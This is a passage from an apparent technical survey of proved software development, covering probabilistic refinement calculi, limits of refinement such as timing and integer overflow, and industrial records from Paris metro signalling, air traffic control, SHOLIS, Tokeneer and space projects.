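McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, use a language called pGCL, which adds probabilistic choice to Dijkstra's guarded commands. Its calculus replaces truth values with numbers. A postcondition becomes a quantity X, and wp(S, X) is the expected value of X that S guarantees from each starting state. If X is 1 when some condition holds and 0 when it does not, the result is the guaranteed probability of that condition. Assignments and sequences work as before, and there are two rules for choices:

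```
S with probability p, otherwise T     p · wp(S, X)  +  (1 − p) · wp(T, X)
free choice between S and T           the smaller of wp(S, X) and wp(T, X)
```

The free choice takes the smaller value because the developer may later choose the worse branch. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses the same rules.

For example, let c be the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let g be a guess that the program chooses freely. To find how likely the guess is to be right, let X be 1 if g = c and 0 otherwise.

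```
Guess, then flip
    before the flip     ½ · (1 if g = 0, else 0) + ½ · (1 if g = 1, else 0)  =  ½
    before the guess    the smaller of ½ and ½                               =  ½

Flip, then guess
    before the guess    the smaller of (1 if c = 0, else 0)
                                   and (1 if c = 1, else 0)                  =  0
    before the flip     ½ · 0 + ½ · 0                                        =  0
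```

Suppose a specification contains a fair coin flip and a guess at its result, which the developer may choose freely. If the guess comes first, it is right with probability ½ whatever the developer does. If the flip comes first, the specification doesn't guarantee any chance of a right guess, because a later refinement may use the result to make the guess always wrong. If both were free choices, their order would make no difference.

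Q refines P in this calculus if wp(P, X) ≤ wp(Q, X) for every non-negative quantity X. A fair coin refines a free choice, since an average is never below the smaller of two numbers. McIver and Morgan can therefore keep random and free choice in one language and develop a random program from a specification that leaves the choice open. Neither a biased coin nor a program that always returns 0 refines the fair coin, because each gives one of the outcomes a probability below ½.

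*Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) treats the leak another way, modeling security as a guessing game and making "the system is secure" a postcondition. Refinement then cannot lower the guaranteed probability of security. In the example, c is secret and an attacker can see g. If the specification sets g with a second fair coin, copying c into g is not a valid refinement. If it leaves g free, the guaranteed probability that g differs from c is zero, so the weakness is visible in the specification before anyone writes code that exploits it. But the developer has to know the probabilities, or at least a lower bound on them, which the shadow does not require.

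### A system that does nothing

A controller that keeps both lights red forever satisfies every safety invariant of the bridge model. The development rules out such a controller with a separate proof that some event is always possible.

Whether a definition of refinement excludes such a system depends on the obligations it imposes. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, describe a buffer that can hold any number of items, implemented by a list with at most ten places. The operation "put" cannot occur when the list is full. If the only obligation is that each concrete step matches an abstract one, the short list refines the unlimited buffer, and so would a list with no places. The applicability condition of forward simulation excludes both lists, because "put" must work wherever the specification allows it. Beckert and Schlager,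 in *Refinement and Retrenchment for Programming Language Data Types*, note that definitions based on partial correctness omit this condition, so a developer has to check which definition a tool uses.

Refinement can destroy requirements about what is merely possible, such as "from every initial state, some run terminates", by removing the runs that satisfy them. Such requirements also don't guarantee that users get what they ask for. Clarkson and Schneider's example of a stronger requirement is that the system eventually answers every request. Removing runs cannot break this requirement because it is a property of single runs. However, a system that never accepts a request satisfies it too, so the specification must also define when the system has to accept one.

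A vague specification can allow useless programs under any definition of refinement. Boiten and Derrick (2005), in *Formal Program Development with Approximations*, consider a garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that frees unused memory. If the specification says that it "periodically collects some memory cells", a program that collects no cells once a year is correct. A useful check is to try to prove that a do-nothing program refines the specification, because if the proof succeeds, a requirement is missing.

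### Execution time

The bisection program for the integer square root and its slower variant refine the same specification. For s = 40, the bisection program takes five passes and the variant takes seven, and the gap grows with s. Weakest preconditions require a program to terminate but don't limit how long it takes.

One remedy is to treat time as data. The developer adds a variable t that starts at zero and goes up by one on each pass, and adds a bound on t to the postcondition. The bound t ≤ 5 for s = 40 then rules out the slower program. However, the calculus treats t like any other variable, so a program could satisfy any bound by ending with the assignment t := 0. Updates to t must therefore follow a rule that the developer cannot change. Converting passes into seconds also requires knowledge of the compiler and the processor.

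Limits on average response time need more care during refinement than deadlines do. Clarkson and Schneider compare a limit on the mean response time within each run with a limit on the mean over all runs. Refinement preserves the per-run limit but may break the overall one by removing fast runs. Running time that depends on a secret can also reveal it, a particular concern in cryptographic code, including code that AI writes.

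### Numbers that run out

The final step to code is sometimes not a refinement. In Java, adding 1 to the int value 2147483647 gives −2147483648, so Java's addition does not refine addition on the mathematical integers. Beckert and Schlager consider two ways to make the step exact. A program could use integers of unlimited size, but this is slower. A specification could use Java's int, but people think in terms of mathematical integers, and quite a few specifications written with machine integers do not mean what their writers intended.

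Retrenchment, which Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced in 1998, allows inexact steps but requires the developer to describe them. It adds two conditions to the usual obligation. The "within" condition limits the cases that the proof has to cover, and the "concedes" condition describes what may happen when the models diverge:

```
if      the abstract and concrete states match, "within" holds,
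        and the concrete operation takes a step,
then    the abstract operation can take a step after which
        the states match again, or "concedes" holds
```

Suppose "put" in the ten-place buffer now reports FULL when a user tries to add an eleventh item, and the buffer enters an overflow state. The abstract buffer stores the item, so the states no longer match. The concedes condition describes exactly the case where the list had ten items, the output is FULL, and only the abstract buffer has gained an item. For the first ten items, the proof is the same as for refinement.

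After a concession, though, the developer cannot simply continue the argument with the next step. In the example, a reset operation empties the concrete buffer, but the abstract buffer has no matching step. Banach and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks the standard proof that every concrete run has a matching abstract run. Properties of the specification therefore do not carry over automatically. *Retrenching the Purse*, by Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, applies the method to the finite sequence numbers of the Mondex electronic purse.

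Boiten and Derrick object that retrenchment can relate any two specifications if the within condition is strong enough. Banach and colleagues agree, because if the condition is "false" there is nothing to prove. But they reply that the conditions at least make the size of the deviation explicit, and that people who know the application must examine them. Boiten and Derrick's main concern is that the method encourages inexact steps throughout a development.

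One proposal is to confine the inexactness to one step. The developer replaces the unlimited buffer with a sequence of buffers with 1, 2, 3 and more places, which approaches the unlimited one. It takes at least 2n + 2 operations to distinguish a buffer with n places from the unlimited one, so larger buffers count as closer. The developer refines the whole sequence at once, leaving n open, and picks a size such as 256 as late as possible. This choice of size, called a "compromise", generally does not preserve correctness, but it is easy to find in the records and to change.

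Boiten and Derrick themselves demonstrate a gap in the approach. Suppose every member of a sequence has an operation that may increase x by up to 2. A developer can refine the nth member's operation to add 2 when n is even and nothing when n is odd. Each refinement is correct, but the new sequence no longer approaches a limit. To prevent this, the developer has to make the same choices for every n, and the paper only sketches how to ensure that.

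Both proposals document a deviation without proving that the final program meets the original specification. For machine integers, the verifier KeY can often supply this proof. Beckert and Schlager treat its method as a form of retrenchment in which the within condition is that no overflow occurs. KeY generates a proof obligation for each arithmetic operation in the program, that the result fits its type, and proves most of these obligations automatically. Where it succeeds, Java's addition gives the same result as mathematical integer addition, and the program needs no runtime overflow checks. No such proof is possible for a buffer that users can fill in practice, so its specification needs a case for a full buffer, just as the number pool needed one for an empty pool.

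## Use in railways

The longest industrial record of proved development comes from Paris. RATP, the city's public transport operator, began using proof in the 1980s, when computers started to replace relays and analogue electronics in the equipment that keeps trains apart.

### SACEM: proving a finished program

SACEM is the train protection system of RER line A, a commuter line through Paris. It cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, call it the first French signalling system in which software played a major role in safety.

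RATP asked Abrial to spend three weeks finding out whether the development process guaranteed a product that matched its original specification. He replied that he couldn't say, because he hadn't seen a specification. *A note on Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025)* (Bowen and Habrias, 2025) quotes his memory of RATP's answer: "There was no specification, so give us a course on specification."

After the validation tests had ended, trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that a few experts used proof, without tools, to find and fix safety faults that the tests had missed. In slides of the same title, Bonvoisin mentions about 20 unsafe scenarios in more than 60,000 lines of code, all corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

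The experts attached preconditions and postconditions to SACEM's existing code and proved them by Hoare's method. The certification authorities then asked for evidence that the postconditions were right. According to Dehbonei and Mejia, engineers used B only then, to write the missing specification of the safety-critical modules. The postconditions they derived from it were more complete than the earlier ones. SACEM is therefore an example of proving finished code rather than developing it by refinement.

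The signalling manufacturer GEC-Alsthom then developed three smaller systems in B from the start. Two were train protection systems, with about 3,000 and 19,000 lines of code. The third, with about 3,000 lines, was an interlocking, which sets switches and signals so that routes cannot conflict. The company had to write its own type checker, provers and Ada translator because it found no adequate tools on the market.

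### Météor

Météor, now line 14 of the Paris metro, opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. RATP had begun paying for the development of Atelier B in 1993, and it required the manufacturer, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train protection software.

Onboard computers report their trains' positions, computers along the track calculate a target that each train must not pass, and another computer manages the line as a whole. To let trains run closer together, the software divides the track into "virtual blocks", which are shorter than the sections that the track sensors can distinguish. On every cycle, it uses the sensors, the reported positions and the results of the previous cycle to work out which blocks might contain a train. It also has to protect trains that have a driver but no onboard computer, because these trains can overrun a signal.

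Matra developed only the safety-critical software in B, about a third of the total according to Abrial in *Formal Methods*. It wrote 115,000 lines of B, from which a translator generated 86,000 lines of Ada. Some accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada, but that figure includes data such as the track layout (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000, *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*). Atelier B generated 27,800 proof obligations. Its prover discharged about 92% of them automatically, and people proved the rest interactively.

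Matra did no unit tests, which check each procedure separately, and kept only tests of complete functions. The argument for omitting unit tests is that a proof covers every input to a procedure, while a test covers only one. Tests of complete functions are still useful because they also check the specification.

RATP did its own checks rather than rely on the manufacturer's proofs. Its team listed situations that must never arise, such as one train's target lying beyond another train, and modelled each function in a different notation. The team ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator and used these models to judge the results. Boulanger and Gallardo report 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

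These figures are hard to reconcile with the account by Lecomte and colleagues, who work for the company behind Atelier B. They write that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, during functional validation, integration, on-site testing or service. Both accounts could be true if all 110 anomalies came from versions whose proofs were unfinished, or if RATP counted differences between the software and the requirements that Matra would have blamed on the specification. Boulanger and Gallardo do not classify the anomalies, so it is unclear from their paper whether either explanation is right, but it does show that independent testing found much to correct during a development by proof.

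### The vital coded processor

A correct program can still give a wrong result if the processor fails. SACEM, Météor and the later Roissy shuttle guard against this with a vital coded processor, which stores every value with a check code.

In a simplified version, each variable has a fixed signature, and the processor stores 97 times the value plus the signature. If x and y have the signatures 11 and 20, it stores x = 5 as 97 · 5 + 11 = 496 and y = 3 as 97 · 3 + 20 = 311. Their sum is 807, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 97. This is the sum of the signatures, which a tool calculates before the program runs. If the processor reads a variable with signature 40 instead of y, the remainder is 51, and the equipment stops the trains. A random error would still produce the expected remainder about once in 97 times, so real systems use a far larger multiplier. They also add a number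 that changes every cycle, which exposes values left over from earlier cycles.

The code detects when the processor executes the program incorrectly. If the program itself is wrong, every remainder will still match its expected value, so the coded processor and the B proofs protect against different errors.

### The Roissy shuttle and a later component

The driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport opened in April 2007. Its developers at ClearSy and at Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, wrote the abstract model almost as a high-level program, with sets and relations as its data. For example, one variable was the set of occupied blocks. Siemens's tools then replaced each set with an array of truth values and each set operation with a loop.

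According to Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), slides from the project, the refinement tools generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The generated code was about 10% less efficient. A mistake in the tools could not produce a wrong program undetected, because Atelier B still generated proof obligations for every step and the team proved them.

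The table compares both projects with a later train protection program that Lecomte and colleagues describe as typical. This program has 233 machines, 46 intermediate refinements and 213 implementations, and runs alongside 110,000 lines of handwritten code that is not safety-critical.

| | Météor | Roissy shuttle | Later program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 184,000 | 101,000 |
| Lines of Ada from B | 86,000 | 158,000 | – |
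| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 | 23,000 |
| Proved automatically | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Proved interactively | about 2,250 | about 1,400 | about 3,900 |

The latest program has the lowest rate of automatic proof, so the rate depends on more than progress in provers. The style of specification is one likely reason for the low rate. The Roissy specification was deterministic and close to an algorithm, which leaves less to prove. The latest program's top-level specification is nondeterministic, and its developers deliberately kept it different from the code because proving that code matches a near-copy of itself achieves little.

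The rates also depend on the proof rules that users add. The Roissy team added 290 rules. A prover validated 243 of them automatically, and people validated 20 entirely by hand. The later program needed 3,000 added rules, and people had to prove about 450 of them.

Abrial estimates that the interactive proofs took 7.1 person-months for Météor and 4.6 for Roissy. He calculated both figures by assuming a rate of 15 proofs per person per day rather than using time sheets, so they provide no information beyond the number of proofs.

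In the measurements given in the Roissy slides, the abstract model took 55% of the effort and the concrete model 24%. Proof took roughly a quarter of the whole project, and studying documents and asking questions about them took almost a fifth. The requirements came from an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and adapting them caused problems that the team discovered only while building the model.

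### Octys: proving that the parts fit together

RATP is gradually automating older metro lines with a train control system called Octys. Different suppliers provide its onboard and trackside computers, which have to be interchangeable. The assembled system could be unsafe even if every supplier met its own specification, and RATP would then probably bear the responsibility.

RATP therefore hired ClearSy to prove in Event-B that the specifications together prevent collisions, derailments on unlocked switches, and excessive speed. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes the work.

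The Météor and Roissy projects started from a specification and proved that the code met it. The Octys proofs are about real trains. They assume that the subsystems meet their specifications, and make other assumptions about brakes, speed limits and train length. The project produces no code, only documents that an engineer can follow without knowing Event-B, each with a short model used to check the reasoning. ClearSy avoided modelling the existing interlocking, whose design varies from line to line. It assumed only that the interlocking was safe before Octys was installed, and proved that each Octys function keeps it safe.

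One of these functions backs up faulty track circuits, the sensors that detect a train on a section of track. A faulty circuit reports "occupied", which is safe but holds up traffic, so Octys can overrule it using its own record of where the trains are. This takes longer than reading the sensor directly. If the delay were too long, a train could seem to vanish as it passed from section 0 to section 1, and the interlocking might move a switch under it. To exclude this, section 1 must appear occupied before section 0 appears free:

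```
section 1 appears occupied, at the latest, at
        (time the front enters section 1)  +  Tmax

section 0 appears free, at the earliest, at
        (time the rear leaves section 0)   +  Tmin
```

Tmax is the longest delay in reporting a train's arrival, and Tmin is the shortest delay in reporting its departure. Between the two events on the track, the train travels its own length, so it is enough that

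Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed.

For a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second, the delays may differ by at most 3.75 seconds. Octys met this condition, but the condition was missing from its documents, so a future supplier could have violated it without knowing.

Another analysis dealt with signals that turn red just as a train reaches them. The trackside computer cannot immediately determine whether the train caused the change by passing the signal or someone cancelled its route. Braking at once would stop trains needlessly, but waiting too long could send one onto a moving switch. The proof yielded the latest safe moment to brake.

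ClearSy checked that deleting any assumption made the proof fail, and read all the source documents for hidden functions that might contradict the models. Déharbe and colleagues found that their informal arguments were far from complete until they had written and proved the Event-B models, though the models were small. They had not finished the work when they published, and they left open whether the suppliers' software satisfies the assumptions, which would need separate proofs about the code. ClearSy had earlier used the approach on a New York subway line, and by 2020 Paris was using it for all its new automatic lines, according to Lecomte and colleagues.

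### What the European standard requires

For most of this period the relevant standard was EN 50128. It "highly recommended" formal methods for software at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the two highest, but also accepted development based entirely on testing. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023, with a deadline of 30 October 2026 for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

The new standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), again highly recommends formal proof of software components at levels 3 and 4. A team that doesn't follow such a recommendation has to justify its alternative, but the standard approves two combinations of techniques for these levels. One combines formal proof, testing and measured test coverage, and the other replaces proof with static analysis, which examines code without running it. A supplier can therefore reach the highest level without a proof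 but still has to test the software. A team that wants to omit unit tests, as Matra did, may reach the required coverage by testing larger parts of the system.

CENELEC also warns that nobody yet knows how to prove a reasonably complex safety program free of faults, particularly specification and design faults. It advises against machine learning at all four levels, partly because nobody can trace a trained program's behaviour back to its requirements. A draft amendment, listed in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify this guidance without changing it.

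European competition rules prevent RATP from requiring B in its tenders, so it asks for B or a method with equivalent power of proof, and several suppliers have chosen other notations. Since 2010, RATP has responded by translating these suppliers' finished software into a formal model and proving safety properties itself, a method called PERF. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, in time to fix them before the new equipment entered service. He estimates that replacing validation tests with such proofs cut the validation workload by about 25%. The Paris record therefore supports proof in general, including proof of finished code, but does not show that correctness-by-construction development is the better way to obtain it.

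### The claim that no faults appeared in service

RATP and ClearSy say that Météor's software has been free of faults in service. In 2016, Bonvoisin wrote that it had not needed modification since the line opened. ClearSy advertised "bug-free generated software" in *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) and made a similar claim in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), which also quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

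The claim covers only the safety-critical software generated from B, not the other two thirds of the software, the hardware or the data about the line. Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP found a great many errors in this data when checking it before the line opened. The 2024 announcement says that engineers "initially" developed the software with B, but it does not say how much of the 1998 version remained after the line was extended.

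The public would know if a fault had caused a collision, but a fault that made a train brake unnecessarily might appear only in maintenance records, which neither RATP nor ClearSy has published. Both companies also have an interest in the method's success, since RATP paid for the tool and ClearSy sells it.

Even a perfect record would be too short to confirm the intended safety level. Seventeen trains running day and night for 26 years would accumulate about 3.9 million hours. With no failures in that time, one could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one per 1.3 million hours. The strictest railway safety level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Many more metros now run software developed in B, so their combined record could come closer to 100 million hours, but the published claims include neither operating hours nor fault counts.

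The record also cannot establish that B was the cause. RATP reports no unsafe behaviour from SACEM in 26 years either, although SACEM's programmers started without a specification and the proofs came after the code. Both systems had a formal specification, proof, extensive testing, a coded processor and a demanding customer.

### Why railways suited the method

Train protection software is unusually easy to model in B. At Météor, each computer runs a single program from beginning to end every 350 milliseconds, without interruption. The data consists mostly of whole numbers, truth values and tables, so B's lack of floating-point arithmetic matters little. A train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also reach a safe state by stopping, so the specification can require the emergency brake whenever something is in doubt.

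RATP tried B for interlockings and judged it not fully suitable, because the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew and none of RATP's suppliers used B for their computerised interlockings. Thales's interlockings for RATP were put through proof after development, using other tools.

Money and regulation influenced the adoption of B in rail as much as its technical fit did. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, attributes B's early concentration in rail to the difficult experience with SACEM and to large investments by RATP, the national railway SNCF and a public research institute. Manufacturers could also spread the cost by reusing their models. By 2020, one Alstom product developed with B was running on more than 100 metros and had about a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control.

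Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of projects that companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some task about ten times faster. Their example is checking the data about a railway line, which may mean comparing 100,000 items with 1,000 rules. People used to spend about six months on this and had to repeat it as the data changed. Once engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language, a program can check the data in minutes, without using refinement.

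## Use in aircraft, spacecraft and air traffic control

Much of the published evidence on proof in aviation comes from the British company Praxis, later part of Altran. Praxis called its process Correctness by Construction, but used the name more loosely than is usual in the refinement literature. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) describes the aim as avoiding errors and finding the remaining ones as early as possible. Engineers write a precise specification, often in Z, move to a design and then to code in small steps, and check each stage before starting the next.

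The checks may be reviews, automatic analysis or proofs. Barnes writes that the proofs more often show that a document or program has some key property than that it refines the previous stage. In the refinement calculus, by contrast, a chain of proved steps links the whole program to its specification. Praxis's programmers wrote the code by hand, guided by the design, and proved selected facts about it. This is closer to proving finished code than to refinement, though they proved the code in small pieces, soon after writing each one.

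### SPARK

For most of these projects, Praxis used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. SPARK leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, such as pointers and recursion. Programmers add annotations, which Ada compilers ignore, to specify the variables a procedure may read or change, as well as preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. A tool called the Examiner works backwards from each postcondition to generate proof obligations. These cover only partial correctness, so programmers need a separate argument that each loop ends.

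The Examiner can also generate obligations about run-time errors, such as overflow or division by zero, even without a postcondition. If the square-root program uses 32-bit integers, the developer must prove that r + q is at most 2,147,483,647 in m := (r + q) div 2, and that m² is within the same limit when it is compared with s. On the first pass, m² exceeds that limit if s is 92,681 or more. Proving all such obligations would still not show that the result is a square root.

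### CDIS and an outside analysis of its faults

CDIS shows air traffic controllers in London information about flights, weather and airport equipment. It went into service in 1993. Hall (2019), its chief designer, describes it as about 200,000 lines of code running on nearly 100 computers. The programmers wrote in C, and the specification used several notations, chiefly one based on VDM. The project took 15,536 person-days, including 1,274 for specification and 1,556 for design.

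Praxis had planned to refine the more critical modules formally. Finney (1998) reports that Praxis made no formal link between specification and design, partly because the operations in the specification had no obvious counterparts in the modules. Engineers did attempt some proofs about the network software, and these revealed a concurrency problem that testing would not have found.

Praxis then gave its fault records to outside researchers. Shari Pfleeger and Les Hatton compared the modules that had a formal design with those that had an informal one:

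| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 102,000 | about 78,000 |
| Changes due to faults before delivery, per 1,000 lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit tests, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per 1,000 lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Praxis's formally designed code needed about a third as many changes after delivery as its informally designed code. But Praxis had used formal design mainly for the critical modules and given those to its best developers. The informally designed code included the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. Pfleeger and Hatton found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code.

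They did find that modules of both kinds were unusually simple, which made the code easier to test. They thought the formal specification was probably the reason, but modules were simple throughout the system, so the project offers no comparison that could confirm this.

### SHOLIS: faults found by proof and by testing

SHOLIS advises ships' crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, by comparing sensor readings with the limits for that type of helicopter. Praxis began work on it in 1993 under a British defence standard that required formal methods. King, Hammond and colleagues report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* that the project took 19 person-years and produced 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, plus 74,000 lines of SPARK annotations.

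The engineers wrote about 150 proofs for the Z documents, mostly by hand. The code generated about 9,000 proof obligations, including 5,900 about run-time errors, and the tools discharged 6,800 of the total automatically. Engineers translated the Z into SPARK preconditions and postconditions by hand. King and colleagues acknowledge that this step could look like a weak link, but they detected very few errors in it.

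The project team recorded the faults found in each phase and the effort each phase took. The table uses the percentages that King and the team published in 1999, but omits phases whose main purpose was not to find faults. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Phase | Share of all faults | Share of all effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
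| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

For the same effort, Z proof found about ten times as many faults as unit testing. Engineers found most of them when they calculated the preconditions of operations. In eleven cases an operation contradicted itself or an invariant, and in seven the specification failed to cover some combination of inputs or results. Six other operations had the expected precondition but did the wrong thing. The engineers noticed these because they had to read the specification closely for the proofs.

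Z proof came first, when more faults were left to find, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. Over the same period and with similar effort, one of those teams also wrote about 300 pages of test cases from the specification and found four faults in it, while proof found 50. Finding such faults is not the main purpose of writing test cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that proof made people read more carefully.

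The comparison between code proof and unit testing is less clear. Code proof began after much of the unit testing was done, and most of the faults it found were run-time errors that would occur only in unlikely circumstances. One fault was serious because a path through the program broke a safety invariant, and a developer could reproduce it by pressing a few buttons. Unit testing found faults in two critical calculations with fractional numbers, for which SPARK's proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. King and colleagues had not compared the severity of the faults, and they caution that 330 faults from one project cannot settle the comparison.

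One procedure in the middle of the program had a postcondition 315 lines long, and the engineers expected a full postcondition for the scheduler to be at least ten times longer. So at that level they proved only selected properties, such as the safety invariants. The device drivers had no formal specification. The team switched off the compiler's optimiser because it contained a bug.

### From the C-130J to iFACTS

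The mission computer of Lockheed's C-130J military transport aircraft runs software written in SPARK. The developers specified its behaviour in tables and converted these into SPARK postconditions. Praxis's edition of Croxford's paper *Breaking Through the V and V Bottleneck* claims that rigorous testing for the US aviation regulator found very few errors and cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. Praxis sold the SPARK tools, and a comparison with an industry norm is weaker evidence than a comparison with a second development of the same software would be.

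iFACTS is much larger. It predicts the paths of aircraft over England and Wales and warns controllers of possible conflicts up to about 15 minutes ahead. Chapman, in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, gives these figures:

| | iFACTS |
|---|---|
| Z specification | over 4,000 pages |
| SPARK and Ada code, without blanks, comments and contracts | 529,000 lines |
| Proof obligations | 152,927 |
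| Proved automatically | 151,026 (98.8%) |
| Proved with rules that users added | 1,701 |
| Checked by people | 200 |
| Largest specification team | 12 |
| Largest implementation team | 130, at four sites |

Work on the requirements began in April 2005, and the system was fully operational in December 2011. Programmers had to discharge every proof obligation before adding code to the shared version. This was practical because the tools could repeat the entire proof in under 15 minutes by splitting it among many processors and storing earlier results.

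The high rate of automatic proof on iFACTS is not comparable with the 83% to 97% of the B railway projects, because the proof obligations Chapman counts show that the code has no run-time errors, whereas those in B show that the code meets its specification. The link between the Z specification and the iFACTS code depended on people who could read Z and design tests from it. The project trained 57 engineers to read Z in three-day courses, and they were reasonably fluent after a week on the job. Eleven learned to write it, which took about three months of practice. Air traffic controllers also learned to read Z so that they could review the specification.

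### Tokeneer and the faults found later

Tokeneer is a security system, but it shows the Praxis process best because its records are public. The US National Security Agency commissioned it as an experiment. The software unlocks a door after checking a person's smart card and fingerprint. Three people working part-time wrote the core, including its specification and proofs, in 260 person-days. The core has 9,939 lines of code and about 8,000 lines of contracts.

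Tokeneer includes a refinement proof, but the proof does not extend to the code. The Z specification left open which of several possible events the software should handle first, and a more detailed Z design settled this. Engineers proved that the design refined the specification and that the specification had the required security properties. They then wrote the code from the design and proved that it had no run-time errors and met some of the security properties. The experiment had a time limit, so they left other properties unproved.

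The project's records became public in 2008. By 2011, outside researchers had found five defects in the core, according to Barnes. Two were harmless and three were potential security weaknesses. Newer versions of the tools would have found one of the three. Proving the remaining security properties would have found another, and measuring test coverage could have revealed the third.

Five defects amount to about 0.5 per thousand lines. Hall claims in *Correctness by Construction* that the method achieves fewer than 0.1. Few programs of this size have been examined so closely, so other projects' lower counts may partly reflect less searching. Barnes also reports that the most significant errors were in 3,697 lines of supporting software, which the same engineers wrote without SPARK or a formal design. The comparison is useful evidence because the same people wrote both parts, although the two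 parts did different jobs.

AdaCore, which develops the current SPARK tools, later translated the program into a newer version of the language. *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that the number of unproved checks fell from 234 to 39, each with a written justification. AdaCore's engineers also deliberately inserted four security flaws, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and the tools detected all four.

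### Event-B in space software

The European project DEPLOY, which ran from 2008 to 2012, tried refinement on spacecraft software. Engineers at Space Systems Finland used Event-B to model part of the onboard software for BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury. Iliasov, Troubitsyna and colleagues report in *Supporting Reuse in Event B Development* (2010) that Event-B had no way to divide a model into modules, which was a serious obstacle for a model of that size. They proposed an extension that lets developers refine modules separately, much as B does with imported machines.

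Lists of applications of the B method often include the Ariane 5 rocket, usually without details of which component was involved, who developed it or what they proved. Without a first-hand account of the work, the claim should count as unconfirmed.

More recent work starts from requirements in ordinary language. NASA's tool FRET lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and translates them into temporal logic. One requirement for a planetary rover reads "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) look back on four projects that used FRET. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 requirements from the industrial partner Collins Aerospace became 42 in FRET, as discussions and test cases revealed more detail. The researchers then struggled to attach the translated requirements to their model of the controller,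 apparently because of its size.

They used Event-B for only two of the projects, a lung ventilator and the rover. FRET cannot translate requirements into Event-B, so they did this by hand. Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so they had to assume a clock. FRET can also record that one requirement belongs under another, and they hoped to turn such pairs into refinement steps. This worked for only some pairs. For example, one ventilator requirement described how start-up begins, and another, listed under it, prohibited connecting the patient during start-up and self-test. These two requirements were equally detailed, so both had to go into the same model.

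The rover's Event-B model covered only route planning and was used to check properties that an automatic model checker could not verify. Of the six requirements listed for the planner, four became axioms, which Event-B takes as given, and two became invariants. A requirement stated as an axiom is an assumption about the planner, so someone still has to show that the real planner satisfies it.

### What DO-178C accepts from proof

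Civil aviation authorities use the standard DO-178C to judge airborne software. Its objectives depend on how serious a failure would be, and level A is the strictest. Developers must show that each stage, from requirements to the executable program, agrees with the one before, and must test the program against its requirements. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) cites a fivefold cost for level A under the previous version of the standard, largely because of test coverage.

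The supplement DO-333 allows proof to replace many of the reviews and tests. The method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and developers must justify their assumptions. Without tests there is no test coverage to measure, so developers must instead show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flow or unreachable parts.

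A proof about source code counts as evidence about the executable program only if there is also evidence that the compiler preserves the proved properties. The optimiser bug on SHOLIS shows why this second kind of evidence is needed. Developers must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

These rules let a manufacturer replace one kind of test at a time and do not require it to build a chain of refinements. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports, for example, that Airbus used the tool Caveat to prove properties of significant parts of the A380's flight control and guidance software. In Paris, by contrast, RATP paid for a refinement tool and required the manufacturer of Météor to use it.

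The software is also less suited to refinement. Flight control involves continuous quantities and rounding, which caused trouble even in SHOLIS's two small calculations. An aircraft also cannot simply stop, as a train can. King and colleagues partly credit their success to having a single program on a single processor, and doubt they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system. The plan for refinement failed on CDIS, which was distributed.

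Some of the difference is deliberate. Hall argues that developers should use cost-effective methods against the major risks, which differs from proving every piece of a program. The SHOLIS figures support putting much of that effort into the specification. Barnes says the biggest obstacle to wider use is the lack of commercially supported tools, because a company may have to maintain its software, and therefore the tools, for 10 or 20 years.

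## What proved development costs, and what changes when AI does the work

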